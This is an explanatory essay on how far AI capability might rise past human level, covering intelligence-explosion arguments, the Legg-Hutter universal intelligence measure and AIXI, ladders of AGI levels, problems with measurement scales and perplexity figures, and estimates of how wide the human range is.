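# How intelligent machines could become, and how that shapes the range of possible futures

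## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to predict the year in which machines will match human beings at most mental work. How much further machines will improve after that is a separate question. They might level off near the abilities of the best human experts, or they might go on improving until no person or organisation could follow what they do. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and about what would finally stop the improvement. Much of the argument over AI's effects on work, science and political power depends on that disagreement, though the people arguing often don't mention it.

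Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Karim, both expect AI to match a typical person at most mental work in 2030. Ruth thinks progress will then level off slightly above the best experts, while Karim thinks it will continue far past them.

Ruth expects expert work to become cheap and plentiful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, calls one version of this "Cognitive Industrialization". In this version, the best systems stop improving, but hardware and software keep getting more efficient, so existing abilities spread widely at low cost. Offices and laboratories change a great deal, but a good human expert can still check a machine's work. Karim expects human-level AI to be an early stage of a longer process. The study also describes this possibility, in which science and technology go through a series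 of transformative changes rather than the single large one many people picture. Human experts in Karim's world can no longer judge the machines' work directly, and keeping control of the machines becomes a problem that employment law and competition policy do not address.

A survey that asked Ruth and Karim only for a date would record them as agreeing.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of Karim's view comes from the British statistician Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.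 He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent machine. He gave no calculation to support this strong claim, which implies that going from the intelligence of an ordinary person to more than that of the cleverest person who ever lived would cost no more than building the ordinary machine.

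Good also suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. Another writer had estimated Keynes's worth at £100 billion or more. Good warned that the machine's value could be positive or negative.

The passage assumes that the range of human intelligence is narrow, that much higher levels are possible, that machines can reach them by their own work, and that reaching them matters enormously. Good named no point at which the improvement would stop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) points out that the process also has to repeat. Each AI builds a better one, and each must be good enough at AI research to keep the sequence going. Ord uses "self-improvement" broadly, for any case in which AI does some or all of the research that produces more capable AI, including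 cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, brought the subject to a general readership with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and the book distinguishes three forms of it:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
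- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, however long they take.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, as Leo and Pablo summarise it in the online encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, requires a group to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and research fields therefore fall short, although they can do things that none of their members could do alone.

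The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide from an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide gives no figure for quality, since it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

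Bostrom held that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. If so, a limit on one form need not limit the others. For example, machines that think very fast but no better than humans might still invent something better. The AI researcher Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, found this conclusion odd, using greatly speeded-up intelligence as his example. His doubt is fair, because extra speed shortens the wait for results a human mind would eventually have reached, and it is an open question whether the design of a better kind of mind is one of them.

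### Levels, ceilings and orders of magnitude

A system's level of intelligence is where it ranks among minds and machines by how well it solves problems and reaches goals across many tasks. The human range runs from the weakest to the strongest human performers, on one task or overall. Both definitions require such a ranking to exist, which some researchers deny.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because AI systems improve unevenly and many of a system's abilities will have passed the human level by the time its weakest ones are good enough for it to count as general.

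AI systems in December 2026 clearly show this unevenness. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to the philosopher Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But Genewein and colleagues, in a November revision of their study, still list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses.

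Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people on virtually all cognitive tasks. Authors set very different thresholds for it. Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues require ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only equalled human experts at everything would fall between their AGI and their ASI, though they accept that one could reasonably call it a form of superintelligence. People who agree on all the facts about a machine may therefore still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

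The choice makes a large difference for Ruth's machines. One of them working alone would slightly outperform any human expert but fall far short of passing the DeepMind test. But software can be copied, memories included, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. Whether a million of Ruth's machines would pass depends on how well they could divide the work.

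A ceiling is a level that a system cannot pass. Physics imposes some ceilings, such as the speed of light, which limits how fast the parts of a computer can exchange information. Other ceilings come from the task. For example, more intelligence does not help a player who already never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses. The method of building AI can also impose a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. If so, the present method would have a ceiling that a different method might avoid. Governments or companies can also set a ceiling by rule. Growth usually slows as a system nears a ceiling, and this slowing is called saturation.

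Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since many people already play it perfectly. Computer programs that easily beat world champions have shown that chess has plenty. Headroom in science, business strategy or persuasion matters much more and is much harder to determine.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Writers on AI apply the term most often to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better chip manufacturing typically accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so higher spending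 and better algorithms must account for the rest, a combined factor of nearly seven.

Ten times the effective compute does not make a system ten times as intelligent. When a forecaster writes that AI could end up "orders of magnitude" above people, the reader needs to know whether this refers to speed, copies, computation or something else. Mathematical models of self-improvement need the same care. Ord points out that several recent ones avoid the difficulty of measuring intelligence by tracking how efficiently AI uses computing power, and that, strictly speaking, they describe a "labour explosion".

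### Six questions, and where the camps divide

The disagreement between Ruth and Karim breaks down into a series of questions, and the answer to each limits which answers to later questions make sense.

1. Is there a scale on which minds and machines can be compared?
2. Where do people sit on it, and how much of it do they occupy?
3. Which ceilings lie above them, and how far up?
4. How far and how fast would self-improvement climb towards those ceilings?
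5. What would the extra intelligence achieve in the world?
6. How different from one another, given all this, are the futures that a forecaster should treat as plausible?

Williams uses the term "superintelligence perspective" for the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. People who hold this view think that intelligence can rise far above the human range, that AI will reach those levels quickly, and that the returns to intelligence (how much more a given rise in intelligence achieves) are high.

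In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the first question because they think human intelligence has no coherent place on any spectrum. People use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They therefore think it is fairer to compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is the more intelligent of the two. They care instead about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Genewein and colleagues also recognise that human performance rises with every new tool, so they hold the tools fixed. Their teams of experts, working for ten years, have only the technology of 2010. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing AI with people limited to 2010 technology measures how far machines have come, but whether people will still have something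 to contribute depends partly on what they can do with AI's help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a fast climb, so they do not think it "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead" than the one they describe. In slides for a World Bank audience, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change he likens to the industrial revolution. This is close to Ruth's world. But a slow climb supports a narrow set of futures less than it seems to, because its speed does not determine how high it goes. A slow climb towards a distant ceiling would still reach Karim's world, only later and with more warning.

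The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper disputes six of the pair's theses, including slow adoption, strict "speed limits" on progress and, in its paraphrase, the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Calling superintelligence meaningless is an objection to the scale, while calling it impossible accepts the scale and places a ceiling close above the human range, a claim that evidence could refute.

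Williams himself sympathises with a broader group of "responsible" sceptics, in which he includes Narayanan. They accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability. But they think that self-improvement may go more slowly than enthusiasts expect, that superintelligence may be patchier and less powerful, and that its effects may take longer to spread. Williams considers none of their arguments decisive, and concludes that the sceptics have to plan for the chance that they are wrong.

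Others do not specify an upper limit. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, discusses one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, that people "should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" when there is no consensus. Nine years later, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, but say nobody can yet reliably forecast where it will level off. Ord expects something to stop an intelligence explosion, but allows that the plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. He also lists limits that people could choose to impose, including monthly caps on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels.

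## How levels of intelligence are ranked and measured

Ruth and Karim's disagreement assumes that intelligence can be ranked, so that machines could stop just above people or go far beyond them. The most ambitious attempt at such a ranking is a mathematical score that applies to every possible machine. It is a natural place to start because the score has a maximum.

### A score for every possible agent

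*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this definition mathematically. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a numerical score of how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

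An agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They considered discounting later rewards instead, but a discount of 5% a step makes an agent plan only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

There are infinitely many environments, so the results cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When a test asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

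Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because there are far too few short programs to go round. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score of an agent π is then:

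Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, meaning every environment whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

An agent's score depends far more on breadth than on skill at a single task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. This program scores higher because it gains a little reward in almost every environment. They acknowledge, however, that it is usually difficult to establish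 which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

### The top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it works through every possible future under every hypothesis, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward. The Legg-Hutter score is an average over the same environments with the same starting weights, so no other agent can beat AIXI on it. This guarantee covers only the average, and Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks.

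No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's score. Finding an environment's complexity would require knowing which of the shorter programs eventually stop and give the right output. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this difficulty to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Even if all the complexities were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the score as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

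The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem. A program in one language can run in any other through a translator of fixed length, so complexities can differ only by that length, which they expected to be small for any reasonable language. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". The arithmetic supports this concern, because a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so two agents with different strengths could easily switch places in the ranking.

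AIXI sets a limit on how much any machine can learn from a given amount of data, because its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes when averaged over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, which suggests that the scale does not stop at the human level. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. Nobody can calculate a human score, so the theory leaves open whether people are close to the top of the scale or barely above the bottom.

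AIXI also differs from any physical machine in being incomputable. It therefore falls outside the class of environments it considers, and it cannot reason about itself as part of the world or about another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with both problems. They also acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure, since people want machines that work in this one.

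### Ladders with human rungs

Other researchers rank systems by comparing them with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates each system on performance and generality. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six levels of performance, starting with "No AI" at level 0. A system can reach a level in a narrow domain or across a wide range of tasks. The ratings depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use.

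Genewein and colleagues identify their AGI with the "Competent" level of this scheme and add two levels at the top. The combined ladder looks like this:

| Level | Threshold | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Morris and colleagues |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Morris and colleagues; AGI for Genewein and colleagues |
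| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Morris and colleagues |
| ASI | Better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, in a tenth of the time or less | Genewein and colleagues |
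| Universal AI | The highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which no computer can reach | Genewein and colleagues |

Researchers can rate even a famous program differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, as a narrow Virtuoso. Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its domain. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only the Emerging level when judged across the full range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

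The more serious defect for an argument about ceilings is that Morris and colleagues place four of their thresholds within the range of human ability and use a single level for everything above it. Ruth's machines, which are slightly better than the best expert, would share that level with Karim's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework, also focuses on human ability. It sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, and criticises earlier tests for covering too few of them and for lacking robust comparisons with people. This should help to establish when machines reach the human level, but it provides no way to rank them beyond that level.

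The comparison with tens of thousands of experts can measure higher levels of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues chose a group roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, which stops them from meeting any standard by building an ASI to do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because readers could easily forget that somebody still has to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

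The experiment with the experts is a thought experiment that nobody could run. Genewein and colleagues say they need only a rough boundary between AGI and ASI, because the Legg-Hutter score implies a continuum with no sharp steps. That is a reasonable use of a score that cannot be computed, as long as nobody treats the distance between the two levels as measured.

### The same order, different distances

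Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. Ord thinks far fewer researchers recognise this problem than recognise the disagreement about what intelligence is. He illustrates the spacing problem with chess.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against one another. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by about 10.

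The same games can show steady, exponential or slowing progress, depending on the measure. If a program starts level with a certain human player and gains 100 rating points a year, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds against that player grow exponentially, increasing tenfold every four years. The percentage of games it wins rises from 50% to 91% in four years, then to 99% after eight and 99.9% after twelve, so its progress seems to be levelling off.

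Ord criticizes papers that contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, because the choice of scale made that progress look linear. General measures of AI have the same weakness, since the same improvement can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. A forecast that AI is improving exponentially or levelling off therefore means little unless the forecaster names the scale.

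One measure of a system can go to infinity while another stays finite. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before making a mistake. If a system fails on one task in 100, it completes about 100 tasks per failure and is 99% reliable. Cutting failures to one in 10,000 makes the first measure a hundred times larger and raises reliability to 99.99%. If the system never fails, the time between failures becomes infinite while reliability reaches 100%. Ord compares this with the equations for a black hole's boundary, which contained an infinity that physicists took decades to recognise as a product of their coordinates.

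One of the most popular measures of AI progress behaves somewhat like a time between failures. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates a "time horizon" from how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. Its tasks take people at most 16 hours, so in practice the horizon cannot rise without limit. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative work, and a different system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

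Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. Taking the logarithm of a quantity changes the shape of its curve, but if the quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo ratings and odds are similar in this sense, while the percentage of games won is similar to neither. A curve that flattens towards 100% is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, because a percentage has to flatten whether or not the ability behind it does. The Legg-Hutter score, which cannot exceed 1, would have to flatten too.

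### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for a measure based on how well a model predicts data, which does not depend on a set of test questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods largely make use of what this produces. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models on this measure and use the results in shared safety standards.

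Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score zero.

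overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. With natural logarithms, as in Raschka's account, each converts into a typical probability for the right token (a geometric mean):

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
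| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These numbers depend on the text used to test the models. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. Code is more regular than most prose, so the same models would probably score quite differently on novels. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

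Ord's warning about distances also applies here. Between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics, the typical probability of the right token rose by only seven percentage points. A reader in 2023 could not have predicted from the loss figures alone that groundbreaking mathematics would appear near 0.76. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 extends a pattern that people discovered only afterwards, although the pattern may well continue.

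The lowest possible loss is also above zero. Even a perfect predictor of a fair die would give the right number a probability of only one in six, for a loss of 1.79 per roll. Text contains similar randomness. Two programmers writing the same function may choose different names for a variable, and no predictor, however intelligent, can be certain which name a programmer will pick. The loss is therefore the sum of the unavoidable randomness in the text and the model's own shortfall, and better training can reduce only the shortfall.

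A model whose loss is close to this floor could still become much more intelligent. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on solving a very hard problem. A model that raised the probability it gave the right answer from 1% to 99% would have gained a remarkable ability, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.0005. Much of what people care about could depend on differences in loss too small to notice on a graph. Reaching the floor can also require more than human ability. For example, if a file contains the product of two enormous prime numbers followed by the primes themselves, the programmer only had to multiply the primes to create it, but a perfect predictor has to factorise the product to predict them.

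A model can also be very capable despite having high perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. They also note that Pachocki himself lists the unknown position of the floor as a difficulty.

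In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the figures but raises two main objections. One is that perplexity "only measures pretraining, so it is missing at least half the picture". After pretraining, developers train models further to reason through problems, write working code and act as assistants. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

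In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much the measure leaves out by examining reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as they did for the leading open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This is close to Mowshowitz's "half", though Ivanov doubts whether the result would carry over to the largest companies' closed models.

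Mowshowitz also objects that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. For example, a total loss of 90 averages 0.90 over 100 tokens, but a developer who divides the same text into 90 longer tokens gets an average of 1.00 from equally good predictions. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its graph may not correct for this. If the newer method needs fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the later models are better than they look. Ord has suggested that the graph's sudden steepening could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of code was small.

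These objections weaken comparisons between companies much more than comparisons within one company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Loss works well for that purpose, but it misses too much to be a good measure of how intelligent the finished system is.

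### Is there one quantity to measure?

Some critics think the search for a scale of intelligence is misguided, because minds may differ in kind and so may not fit on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is not a meaningful description. Kelly pointed out that squirrels remember where they have hidden thousands of acorns, which few people could do.

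The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that intelligence is measurable but thinks most people measure the wrong thing. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 100 games and the other from 100 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Ord describes the quantity as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in.

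The Legg-Hutter score accounts for how quickly an agent learns but not for how much computation it uses. It counts rewards from the beginning of an agent's life, so an agent that takes too long to learn scores lower. AIXI, the most intelligent agent by this score, would use an infinite amount of computation, so a ranking by ability per unit of computing power would put it last.

Research in psychology partly supports the single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. One number therefore carries a good deal of information about a person's abilities. It may not for a machine, because a developer can train a system to excel at programming while leaving it mediocre at something else. Current AI systems are extremely uneven in this way, which strengthens Kelly's objection.

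In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. This description does not require a single number. We can see that people have far more control over the future than squirrels do without giving either an intelligence score. If machines came to predict and steer better than people in nearly every domain that affects who controls what, the consequences would be the same whether or not both could be placed on one scale. However, a system might be superb at predicting how proteins fold and poor at predicting how voters will react, so a claim that machines are better in nearly every domain needs support in each domain separately.

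Claims about headroom do not need a single number either, since they compare performance on one task at a time. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends treating mixed collections of tests as loose or partial orderings, or as sets of milestones. In a partial ordering, one system ranks above another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. If each does better on some tasks, neither ranks above the other. Karim could state his whole view in these terms by predicting that future systems will outperform the best people at practically everything, by margins that matter.

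He could not say that those systems will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, or that people stand near the bottom of the range of possible minds. Both claims require measuring distances between levels of intelligence, and no existing measure does this for intelligence as a whole. He could still use units that have a clear meaning for a particular task, such as hours of work, money or error rates. The expert test of Genewein and colleagues uses units of this kind, comparing machines with a number of people working for a number of years. A group of 20,000 people is twice as large as one of 10,000, though it may not be twice as good at solving the problem.

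Kelly's argument supports Ruth's forecast less than she might expect. If intelligence has many dimensions, machines could have a lot of room to improve on some and none on others, and the argument gives no reason to think the limits are near the best human performance. To defend her forecast, Ruth has to show, for each important task, that there is little room to improve on the best experts.

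## How wide the human range is, and whether progress stops there

Ruth expects machines to level off slightly above the best human experts. Something would have to hold them there, and Yudkowsky has long argued that nothing does. In lectures on the intelligence explosion, he often drew two lines. The first ran from the "village idiot" to Einstein and showed intelligence as people meet it in everyday life. The second, which he thought more useful for AI, had a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with a long stretch to their right.

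Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* justifies the second line by comparing brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by at most a few minor genetic adjustments. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between either man and a chimpanzee is far larger, and that the chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he replied that Einstein should be "way off on the right", where Yudkowsky would put something like a computer the size of Jupiter.

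If the human stretch of the line is so short, AI might cross it almost at once. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, many people would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Governments and employers would not have years to adjust while machines were at a roughly human level.

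### Broken copies of a good design

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on how AI is likely to develop. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) accepts that human brains are nearly identical but rejects the conclusion that AI would therefore cross the human range quickly. Grace argues that a less able brain may be a damaged copy of the same design, and that repairing damage is much easier than inventing the design.

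She imagines an enthusiast with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The enthusiast is also building a car from scratch. It is not yet as fast as the slowest car in the yard, but the enthusiast expects it to reach rocket-car speeds soon after it passes two miles an hour. But the slow rocket car is slow only because its fuel tank is broken, which someone could mend in an afternoon, while the home-made car is about two centuries of engineering behind.

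People can be impaired to any degree, and Grace uses death as the extreme case. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and AI surpassed dead people long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass the living.

She has a genetic reason to expect many slightly damaged copies. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of these mutations affect the brain, the balance between mutation and selection largely determines how much people differ in intelligence. People would differ in this way whether a better brain were easy or almost impossible to design. An AI engineer can therefore learn very little from these differences about how hard the next improvement will be, unless the harm done by a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

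This argument removes one reason to expect a fast crossing of the human range, but it gives no reason to expect a slow one. One reader asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better copies of a single design. She answered that the best AI at any time is the best anyone has designed, so it would be strange for engineers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. That was a reasonable answer in 2015, but developers have since made much of their progress by training larger versions of similar designs on more data, which is close to what the reader had in mind.

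The argument also doesn't settle how wide the human range is. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that it is wide compared with the range below it. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover 100 metres in half the time of mediocre ones. A contributor to the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* calls the range narrow, finding that almost all people fall within a factor of two or three of one another on abilities that have an absolute scale.

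The sprinters fit both accounts, since a twofold difference in speed is large when the comparison is with a mediocre runner and small when it is with a jet aircraft. Alexander has the same difficulty with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). Ord's warning about distances applies to Yudkowsky's line as much as to any graph of AI progress.

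### How long machines took to cross the range

Years are at least a unit that everyone accepts. In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of estimates of how long AI had taken to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human performers. These crossings are now history:

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
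| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| Recognising objects in pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from when a program was rated about 800, a beginner's rating, to when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating before or since. It does not count Kasparov's defeat in 1997 as the end, because winning one match did not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The starting figure is uncertain because it comes from a graph in a 1999 book, and AI Impacts could not find the graph's sources.

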